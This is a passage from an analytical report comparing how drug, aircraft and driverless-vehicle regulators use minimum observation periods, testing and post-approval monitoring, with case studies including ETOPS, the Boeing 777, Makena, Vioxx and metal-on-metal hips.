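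For the drugs that qualify, regulators have replaced a fixed period with a condition on the evidence. They did so after about sixty years of experience with two-year rat studies, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of product.

### Why life-threatening diseases are exempt

E1's title limits it to non-life-threatening conditions. The guideline does not explain why, but the reason is easy to infer. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, few would live to suffer a side effect that begins in month nine, and many would die while the company waited to rule it out. A 3% risk of serious harm could block approval of a tablet for high blood pressure but would matter little for a drug that doubles the survival time of dying patients. The same reasoning explains why E1 calls for more patients when a drug's benefit is small.

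The exemption removes a minimum for safety data, but the company still has to run a trial long enough to show that the drug works. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that companies rarely continue a trial longer than that. Of the 27 medicines in their intermediate group, which had a median of 878 people, 20 were for cancer. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage, which shortens the trial further.

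The case for the exemption weakens if the drug works well, because a drug approved on short-term data for patients with little time left may then be taken for decades. *Long-term safety of medicinal products* (2025), a proposal from CIOMS, a Geneva organisation that writes guidance on drug safety, gives examples. Cancer patients in long remission can develop a second cancer. People with HIV now live long enough on their medicines to be at risk of heart disease, and children with some once-fatal rare diseases survive and develop side effects as adults.

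### Follow-up after approval

Some harms take so long to appear that no regulator could reasonably wait for them. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, builds up in the lungs over months or years and can scar them. Other harms depend on an event that a trial may not include. Patients who have taken benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) for a long time can have withdrawal symptoms when they stop. A trial in which everyone keeps taking the drug would not reveal these symptoms, however long it lasted.

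For such harms, regulators move part of the observation to the years after approval. Gene therapy is the extreme case. A single treatment can permanently change a patient's cells, and regulators commonly require companies to follow patients for around 15 years (usually up to 15 in the United States, and more than 15 according to CIOMS). If approval had to wait for that follow-up, a therapy that entered trials in 2026 could not be approved before 2041, and many of the people it was meant for would die before then.

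Follow-up of this kind can't replace observation before approval. Someone who takes a daily tablet can stop if researchers discover a harm in year eight, but a patient can't stop a gene therapy that has already altered their cells. The discovery can still protect people who have not yet had the treatment and help doctors know what to look for in those who have.

Somebody also has to keep monitoring patients for 15 years. At a meeting minuted by CIOMS (2026), regulators asked who would maintain the patient registers when a product passes to another company or its maker no longer exists. Participants also warned that voluntary reports from doctors become less reliable over time, because fewer doctors think to connect a new illness with an old treatment. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite American reviews which found that companies were often slow to start and finish the studies required after approval,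 and sometimes did not do them. A European review was more favourable, but it counted starting a study as progress.

In its 2025 proposal, CIOMS argues that E1 is out of date. Its strongest point is that E1 applies only at approval and offers no method for deciding which drugs need years of follow-up. CAR-T therapies, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer, have caused second cancers and nerve damage long after treatment. CIOMS is less convincing when it objects that E1 rigidly requires 1,500 patients, which is impossible for rare diseases. E1 only anticipates 1,500 and allows smaller numbers where few people have the disease. One of the proposal's own examples, the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, also falls outside E1 because it is life-threatening.

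### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The European Medicines Agency still listed E1 as current in mid-2026. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), a summary of the June ICH assembly by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, mentions a new annex on clinical trial practice and a revised process for choosing topics, but no revision of E1.

A replacement may be in development. A CIOMS working group on long-term safety first met in December 2025 and by June 2026 had draft chapters ready for its members to review, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026). CIOMS working groups usually take two to four years, so guidance might appear between late 2027 and late 2029. Regulators would then have to decide whether to adopt any of it.

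The European Union also agreed in December 2025 on its first major overhaul of medicines law in over 20 years, with a final parliamentary vote provisionally listed for November 2026. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) advises companies to prepare for changes to data protection, market exclusivity and shortage warnings. None of these changes affects how long patients must take a drug before approval.

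A faster review can require a company to finish observing a medicine earlier in the process, without reducing the amount of observation required. Under E1, a company can normally submit the twelve-month data after its application, but for a priority drug in the United States it must include them in the first submission. The drafters did not explain why, but presumably the FDA decides on priority drugs too quickly for later data to arrive in time. Australia's regulator, the TGA, follows E1 but did not adopt the paragraph on submitting data later, because it has to reach its decisions within legal deadlines.

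## How aircraft and automated vehicles earn approval through operating time

Aviation regulators set their minimums mostly in flight hours, and California sets its minimum for driverless vehicles in miles. Unlike the one-year minimum for a medicinal tablet, these minimums take less time to meet if a company uses more aircraft or cars.

### The 300-hour test

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must fly it for a minimum number of hours to check that it works reliably. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, quotes the rule, section 21.35(f) of the federal aviation regulations. The minimum is 300 hours for aircraft with turbine engines of a type that no certified aircraft has used before, and 150 hours for other aircraft. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same hours in Britain. The United States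 exempts gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes, according to the FAR/AIM, a handbook of the regulations.

These function and reliability tests are meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and function properly. ("Technical certainty" is a wrong answer in ARSA's training quiz.) Common faults, such as a leaking pump or a generator that keeps cutting out, can appear during the test hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), testers who find a problem that would make further results meaningless or further flying too dangerous must stop until the manufacturer has corrected it.

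The test aircraft also has to be close to the finished product. European guidance quoted by the training firm Sassofia (2023) allows a manufacturer to count hours flown with engines and systems that do not differ significantly from the final version, but at least 150 of the 300 hours should be on an aircraft built to the production standard.

Three hundred hours is far too short to measure how often a modern engine fails. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates 600 engine-hours in that time. If neither engine fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 failures per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 250 times the rate the FAA accepts for long ocean flights. Even an engine type that failed at ten times the accepted rate would have an 89% chance of completing the 300 hours without a failure.

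Regulators can learn much more about a design from a failure during the test hours than from a test without failures. In a review of similar tests, published in the Federal Register (2003), the FAA reasoned that a significant design failure is so unlikely during a test of one aircraft that, if a failure does occur, the design is probably unsuitable.

If a manufacturer materially alters a type of aircraft, for example by fitting a different type of engine, an airline normally has to fly its own proving tests, with at least 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans. It can't carry ordinary passengers on those flights, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

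### How twin-engine airliners got permission to cross oceans

For decades, American airlines could not normally fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The FAA had assumed that they were less safe than aircraft with three or four engines, particularly over long distances. The rules for flying beyond this limit are called ETOPS, now short for extended operations.

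The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit on flying time from an airport grew. In 1977 the agency allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go 75 minutes from an airport. In 1985 it set out how airlines could qualify for 120 minutes, which opened routes between the United States and Europe, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180.

To get these permissions, manufacturers and airlines needed a service record. A manufacturer first had to qualify each combination of aircraft and engine. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet, though it could accept fewer if other evidence compensated. It then checked how often engines stopped in flight or crews shut them down. The target was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute permission and 0.02 for the 180-minute one. A combination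 that met only the first target could fly at 120 minutes if the manufacturer showed that its planned repairs would reduce the rate to 0.02. After a year at 120 minutes, the combination could move up to 180.

The FAA does not explain how it arrived at 250,000 hours, but that is enough to distinguish the two rates fairly well. Over that many hours, an engine type with the higher rate would average 12 or 13 shutdowns, compared with five at the lower rate. An engine type with the higher rate would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time.

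The shutdown rate matters so much because both engines usually have to fail before the aircraft is in serious danger. If each engine fails independently at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two shuts down on a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, so both would fail on roughly one flight in 42 million. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the chance of a double failure to a quarter, while doubling the length of the diversion only doubles it.

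This calculation leaves out anything that stops both engines at once. In August 2001 the crew of a twin-engine airliner did not realise that the aircraft was leaking fuel, and had to land in the Azores without engine power. Even an excellent engine service record would not have prevented this. The FAA's 2007 rule therefore added a low-fuel warning to the requirements for new designs.

Each airline also had to qualify. A 75-minute approval required no prior experience, a 120-minute approval required 12 consecutive months of operating the aircraft, and a 180-minute approval required another 12 months of flying at 120 minutes. These calendar minimums tested the airline's maintenance and planning more than the engines. The FAA could shorten them or accept equivalent experience. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes an accelerated method that lets an airline start at up to 180 minutes.

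The FAA can also withdraw an airline's approval. It judges fleets on their engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months, but a single shutdown can push a small fleet over the limit. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed the limit after one shutdown and might stay above it for a year. The FAA has therefore said that it will not revoke an approval on the rate alone. It first looks for a common cause, and if it finds one, it may reduce the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval.

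Airlines made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half the lowest rate the FAA had once thought the industry could achieve. The agency gives much of the credit to manufacturers, who had to keep correcting the causes of shutdowns to stay below the limit.

### How the Boeing 777 skipped the waiting

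Boeing wanted the 777 to be allowed to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service. Existing guidance would first have required about 250,000 engine-hours of service and then a year of flying under a 120-minute limit. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) sets out what the agency would accept instead.

| What service experience had provided | What the FAA required for the 777 |
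|---|---|
| Engineers learned what caused shutdowns and corrected it | Boeing had to identify the problems on its earlier aircraft and show how the new design avoided them |
| Engines aged over thousands of flights | One engine of each type had to complete the equivalent of 3,000 flights in a ground test |
| Aircraft met varied weather and ordinary airline maintenance | For each engine type, one aircraft had to make 1,000 flights like those of an airline, at least 500 of them with an aged engine |
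| The FAA measured the shutdown rate | An FAA board compared the failures in testing with those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes |
| Faults appeared before the long flights began | Boeing had to correct safety-related faults before approval and track new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of service |

The FAA also required the 777's design to prevent engine shutdowns. Earlier airliners only had to be able to fly safely after a shutdown, so preventing one had not been a major aim.

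The 3,000 flights were based on evidence about how long problems take to appear. On aircraft that the FAA had already assessed for ETOPS, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 flight cycles (one cycle is a take-off and landing). The FAA also said that random failures had contributed little to unreliability. Most problems came from mistakes in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could have found.

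Two of the seven commenters on the proposal opposed 180-minute approval without any experience in service. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. A third commenter doubted that any completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough at the start.

The FAA responded with the example of the Airbus A320. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit for 180-minute approval, and it took 16 months to fall below that limit. But the fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown so few hours, and the FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable all along.

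That interpretation is reasonable, but a successful test has the same problem with small numbers. A commenter pointed out that testing could not statistically demonstrate such low failure rates. The FAA agreed and left the shutdown-rate limit out of the 777's conditions. It relied instead on past experience, in which designs with few problems in testing generally had few in service.

If a serious fault needed a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or allow only a shorter diversion. Boeing and the engine makers also had to run a test engine on the ground and keep its total use above that of any engine in service, so that faults would tend to appear in the test engine first. Airlines still needed their own approval.

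The FAA approved the first version, with Pratt & Whitney engines, on 30 May 1995, about a week before United Airlines began commercial flights. FlightGlobal reported at the time that European authorities were preparing to allow only 120 minutes. The FAA approved versions with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines in October 1996.

### What happened to the engines

None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown during its first year in service. The highest 12-month shutdown rates after that were 0.018 per 1,000 engine-hours for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric. The FAA's 2003 review describes all three as within the limit of 0.02, although General Electric's rate exceeded it for one month.

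Despite these low shutdown rates, the FAA was worried during the first two years because significant design problems kept appearing. Its review lists 24 incidents, including a bearing that failed at 37,000 feet and a crack four or five inches long in a gearbox housing. If every incident had ended in a shutdown, the rates would have been significantly higher. The review links two of the shutdowns to plastic shipping caps left in the engines' oil lines during an upgrade.

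The engine makers could have discovered most of the early failures before approval. When they took the engines apart after the 3,000-cycle tests, they noticed parts in unusual condition but recorded these as minor deviations from normal. Some of the same conditions later led to shutdowns or diversions. The tests had run long enough to show the first signs of trouble, so closer inspection would probably have helped more than longer tests.

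In 2003 the FAA changed the test programme to require a complete teardown of the 3,000-cycle engine and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also replaced the 1,000 flights with a demonstration of long flights and diversions, which Boeing could divide among several aircraft. Only 91 of the original 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more. A series of short flights includes many take-offs and climbs, when most shutdowns happen, but each flight may be too short for trapped water to freeze at high altitude.

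Boeing's next attempt to shorten the process went worse. It put a new generation of the 737 through most of the 777 programme, but without the 1,000 flights. The aircraft did well in testing, and the FAA agreed to consider it for 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service instead of 250,000. The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown.

By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown gives an upper bound on the shutdown rate of 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, four times the limit for 120 minutes. The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 hours, while the FAA was still assessing the aircraft. Five more followed by the end of July, and the rate peaked at 0.085. Airlines were putting new 737s into service so quickly that incidents occurred faster than engineers could fix the known faults. The FAA gave its approval about a year after the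 aircraft entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours, so the shortcut took more hours than the normal route.

In 1994 the FAA expected the 777's tests to reveal "virtually all" potential causes of shutdowns. By 2003 it accepted that design and testing do not guarantee the reliability that a service record can show. They produce an aircraft that regulators can manage safely once it is flying, provided that someone reports faults promptly and the FAA can order repairs or stop the long flights. The agency argued that this oversight would also have kept the 737 safe if it had approved the aircraft before the first shutdown, which is plausible but was never tested.

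In 2007 the FAA made the 777's route part of its general regulations. A manufacturer of a twin-engine aircraft can now rely on service experience, additional analysis and testing before the aircraft enters service, or a combination of the two. The service-experience route still requires 250,000 engine-hours unless the FAA accepts compensating factors, according to the September 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. The FAA also continued to extend the 777's own permission, approving versions with certain General Electric engines for up to 330 minutes in December 2011, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

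### Driverless vehicles in California

California also widens permission for automated vehicles in steps, but it counts miles. Under rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to operate commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

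Before the heavy-vehicle rule, California did not allow companies to test or deploy autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, while driverless trucking advanced in states such as Texas, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the DMV then worked on rules to allow them, according to Mishra (2026). The new mileage requirement therefore came with access to a market that had been closed to truck developers.

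The DMV announced the mileages without giving reasons. Trucks cover more miles in a working day and can do more damage in a crash. Either difference could justify requiring more miles for trucks, but neither explains why the requirement is ten times as high.

The required distances are small for a company with a fleet. Ten cars averaging 25 miles an hour for eight hours a day would finish 50,000 miles in 25 days, and twenty trucks averaging 50 miles an hour for ten hours a day would finish 500,000 miles in 50 days. Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing death rates with human drivers would take 275 million miles, which is 5,500 times the requirement for cars.

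Fifty thousand miles is not enough to compare even ordinary crash rates. Human drivers have an estimated 382 crashes per 100 million miles, and a car that crashed twice as often would have a 68% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. The 500,000 miles required of trucks is more informative. If the same human rate applied to trucks, one that crashed twice as often as human drivers would have only about a 2% chance of completing that distance without a crash. A truck exactly as safe as a human driver would have about a 15% chance, so a rule requiring no crashes would reject most trucks that were as safe as human drivers.

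Like the 300 hours for aircraft, the miles are mainly useful for finding common faults. They are also a crude measure, since a mile on an empty road is much easier than a mile past a school when classes end. The DMV's other requirements partly make up for this. Manufacturers have to report system failures, vehicles that get stuck and episodes of hard braking, all of which are far more common than crashes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its vehicles operate. This lets it narrow a permission without cancelling it, much as the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time.

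### When testing can replace time

In both industries, a company gets wider permission as its record grows and can lose some of that permission if its record worsens. Some people propose the same approach for access to AI models. A company can sometimes get wide permission at the start, as Boeing did for the 777. Boeing and the FAA could replace service time with testing because they had detailed records of how earlier engines had failed and how soon. They also knew how to provoke many of those failures, for instance by vibrating an engine or running it through thousands of simulated flights.

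A similar list would be much harder to write for a driverless car, because many of its mistakes depend on what other people do on the road. A manufacturer can test the situations it has thought of, but to justify a short test it would also need some evidence that few new kinds of mistake appear after a certain distance, and California's fixed mileages do not provide that evidence.

One commenter on the 777 proposal raised the same difficulty for aircraft, asking how much service experience the FAA would require if a manufacturer used technology with which it had no relevant experience. The FAA declined to set an amount. It replied that the manufacturer would have to test the new technology and that some earlier lessons would still apply, such as designing connectors so nobody can plug them in the wrong way round. This is the least convincing part of its case, because good connectors prevent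 one known mistake but don't help predict how long a new technology has to run before its own faults appear. The 3,000-cycle figure doesn't settle that either, since it came from engines whose faults people had already seen.

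## What happened when a shorter period was accepted

The FAA has let manufacturers replace service time with testing for only a few airliners, but drug regulators accept less observation much more often. In cancer alone, the FDA granted accelerated approval to 129 drug uses between 2013 and 2023, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Most Cancer Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval Do Not Improve Survival*. In each case the company could sell the drug on early evidence, provided it finished the research afterwards.

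A high rate of later problems among drugs approved after short trials does not by itself show that longer trials would have prevented them. Regulators are most willing to accept a short trial when the patients are very ill and the drug is of a new kind, and such drugs would probably have more problems than average after a trial of any length.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases in 1992, after patient groups asked for a more flexible standard. To show that a cancer drug prolongs life, researchers normally have to wait until enough patients have died in both the treated and comparison groups, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, the company instead measures a surrogate endpoint, such as whether tumours shrink. The FDA has to judge the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit,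 but it doesn't require proof.

The company then has to run a post-approval study, usually called a confirmatory trial. If the drug turns out to help patients, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval but does not have to.

A drug can shrink tumours within weeks or months without lengthening patients' lives, for instance if the tumours soon grow back or the side effects are bad enough to cancel the gain.

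Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) were no longer approved, and decisions on seven (15%) were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, for 20 of the 46 (43%).

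All 20 were among the 29 conversions, so the FDA gave regular approval to the other nine uses without a demonstrated benefit of that kind. It can accept other evidence, such as a longer time before the cancer starts growing again.

Some of the other 57% of these treatments may still work. The seven unfinished trials had no results to count, according to Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024), and the researchers left out evidence from other large studies. Without those seven, 20 of the remaining 39 treatments, or 51%, had a demonstrated benefit. That figure may be slightly too high, because the unfinished cases are probably worse than average. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, an analysis of 102 converted approvals, links a large benefit in the confirmatory trial to quick conversion,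 and a low benefit or safety concerns at the start to delay.

Liu and colleagues also had no comparison group of cancer drugs that took the ordinary approval route. Waiting would have kept both the useful and the useless treatments from patients for some years, without making any of the 46 work better.

Often nobody knows which kind a treatment is. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 accelerated cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, including some of the 46. There was evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30. For the other 33, it was unknown whether patients lived longer.

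### Makena

Makena is a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 and withdrew that approval twelve years later. Witten (2023), who presided over the FDA's hearing on the drug, describes the history in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*.

In the trial that led to approval, fewer women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks. The drug was meant to make babies healthier, but the researchers had not designed the trial to measure whether it did. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a sign that the babies would probably benefit.

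The confirmatory trial of Makena had 1,708 patients, almost four times as many as the original trial. The babies of the women who took the drug were no healthier than the others. The drug also did not reduce early births, the effect that had justified its approval.

In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, with immediate effect. According to BioPharma Dive, the manufacturer had asked for time to let women finish their treatment and to use up the remaining stock. The FDA's leaders refused because they could not justify any risk without good evidence that the drug worked. They left the details to the drug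 centre.

The withdrawal procedure took two and a half of the twelve years. The confirmatory trial took much longer. It started enrolling women in 2009, before the approval, and finished in 2018.

Approval can slow a confirmatory trial. If a woman can get the drug from her own doctor, she has little reason to join a trial where she might get a placebo. The patient representative at the hearing said that in this position she would find a way to get the drug. Most of the women in the confirmatory trial lived outside the United States. The manufacturer argued that a further trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market, and at least one adviser also feared that withdrawal would discourage women from joining. Witten thought a trial would be harder with the drug on sale, but she did not think the FDA should base its decision on that.

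A longer observation period would not have kept Makena off the market, because a pregnancy is over within months and the first trial lasted long enough to record the births. But the trial had too few women and did not properly measure the babies' health. Requiring a trial large enough to do so would have stopped the drug.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must now report their progress about every six months. Congress also simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval. An FDA spokeswoman quoted by HealthDay (2024) said this would let the agency act more quickly. The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already begun that case.

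The enrolment targets may matter more than the faster withdrawals. Makena's trial was already under way at approval, so requiring that alone would have changed nothing. It is too early to judge the reform from Liu and colleagues' figures, since all 46 approvals came before it.

### Later safety problems

While Liu and colleagues studied whether the drugs worked, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied how often new safety problems emerged after approval. Their study, summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, covered all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted a safety event whenever a company withdrew a drug over safety, the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), or the FDA issued a public safety communication.

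By February 2017, 71 of the 222 drugs (32%) had had at least one such event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

The researchers then compared drugs with different characteristics, adjusting for the others.

| Characteristic | Rate of safety events relative to the comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
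|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Approval close to the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06 to 3.52 |
| Psychiatric drug | 3.78 | 1.77 to 8.06 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of events. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a 15% increase to a fourfold one.

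Some of the difference may come from smaller and shorter trials, and some from the patients, because very ill people have more complications and take more drugs at once. The statistical adjustment covered the broad type of disease but could hardly capture every reason the FDA chose the faster route. The disease clearly matters, since 60% of psychiatric drugs had events, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood disorders, according to Fricker. Cancer drugs often take the accelerated route, yet their group had the lowest rate.

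Companies also have to keep studying a drug after accelerated approval, which gives them more chances to discover its side effects. In this research, a safety event is an action by a regulator or company, so it depends on how hard people looked for harm as well as on how dangerous the drug was.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action. That figure is not comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes routine additions to the warnings on a drug's label. The share was 79% among drugs that the FDA converted to regular approval and 55% among those withdrawn. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if doctors learn more about the side effects of drugs that they prescribe more widely and for longer.

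Accelerated approval was associated with more safety events, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as drugs it reviewed for longer. According to KQED's *Nearly a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs Had Safety Problems*, Downing and colleagues suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, so reviewers can finish sooner. Even when the review was short, the company may have followed its patients for years before it filed.

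Many of these problems came to light because far more people were taking the drug by then, so a trial lasting the median of 4.2 years would not necessarily have caught half of them. KQED mentions earlier work by the same Yale group, which found that most of the main trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, researchers who follow 1,000 patients for four years will probably still miss it.

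### Approvals just before a deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine on the effects of time pressure on FDA drug reviews. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others, and approvals cluster just before it.

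Carpenter and his co-authors reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a boxed warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

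The researchers first defended their figures, then corrected them. In the revised version, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too.

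The correction reduced the ratio between the groups to three, from almost five. The effect was so large because there were few cases, about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The association remained after the correction, and Downing and colleagues later found a weaker one in a sample that only partly overlaps with Carpenter's.

A deadline shortens only the review, so if deadlines did cause these problems, they must have done so by rushing the reviewers. In a follow-up study covering a longer period, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) suggest that the last stage of a review gets too little attention when a deadline is close. In that stage, the agency settles the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks.

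The deadline itself may not have caused the later problems. Reviewers can approve a clean application early, but may keep working on one that raises difficult questions until the deadline forces a decision. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems later even if the deadline did no harm, which would also explain why drugs with short reviews did so well. A fairer comparison would be with equally troublesome drugs that had no deadline. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical matching to get closer to that comparison, and they still include the usual caveats about drawing causal conclusions from observational data.

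### Rofecoxib

CTV News lists the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, among the near-deadline approvals that went wrong. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck, its manufacturer, withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, an estimate Merck disputed.

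Merck had exceeded the usual minimum. About 800 patients with osteoarthritis had taken rofecoxib for a year or longer, eight times the minimum number in the E1 guideline.

The evidence that led to the withdrawal came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Its 2,586 participants took the drug or a placebo for up to three years. The rofecoxib group had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, and the placebo group had 0.78.

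At those rates, 800 patients would have had about 12 such events in a year on the drug and about six without it. Even if Merck had followed an equally large placebo group for the whole year, chance alone would have produced a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had no particular reason to blame a painkiller.

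When Merck's researchers published the trial in 2005, they wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. If so, rofecoxib would be a clear case of a harm that takes longer to appear than the observation period lasts, and no one-year requirement could have revealed it. The claim also helped Merck in court, where it could argue that the drug had not harmed people who took it for less than 18 months.

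The evidence for the claim turned out to be weak. The researchers had used a different statistical method from the one they said they would use to test whether the relative risk changed over time. They reported a p-value of 0.01, but the method they had described gave 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. In 2006 the New England Journal of Medicine published a correction that removed the statement about 18 months from the article's summary. Critics had also pointed out that the trial had too few early events to show that the first 18 months were safe.

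Another trial suggests that the danger started much sooner. In VIGOR, which Merck published in 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib group had 20 heart attacks, three of which the published article left out, and the naproxen group had four. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule that out, and the FDA did not add the findings to the label until 2002.

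If the risk from Vioxx was there from the start, a one-year trial was long enough to find it, but Merck would have needed several thousand patients and a placebo group that stayed in the trial for the whole year. The need for longer trials is probably the wrong lesson to draw from this drug, although the claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months is still a popular argument for them.

### Metal-on-metal hips

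Artificial hips with metal on both sides of the joint are a better example of a late harm. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that moves in a plastic socket. The plastic wears down, so manufacturers hoped an all-metal joint would last longer in younger, more active patients.

In 2005, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling an all-metal hip implant called the ASR XL in the United States without having to run a clinical trial first. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of medical device after showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have entered the market the same way. Researchers later traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

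As the joint's metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed particles of cobalt and chromium. In some patients the particles damaged the surrounding muscle and bone until the joint loosened or became too painful to use, and a surgeon had to replace it. A testing machine can put a joint through millions of simulated steps in a few months, but it has no living tissue to react to the particles.

DePuy recalled the ASR XL hip implant in August 2010, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XL hips within five years, compared with about 3% of conventional hips. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR XL or a closely related DePuy implant.

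A trial with only 200 patients in each group could have detected this. Within five years, surgeons would have replaced about 26 of the ASR XL hips and six of the conventional ones, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But the trial would have had to last for years. Even a much larger trial would have revealed little if it had stopped after six months, because few of these joints failed that early.

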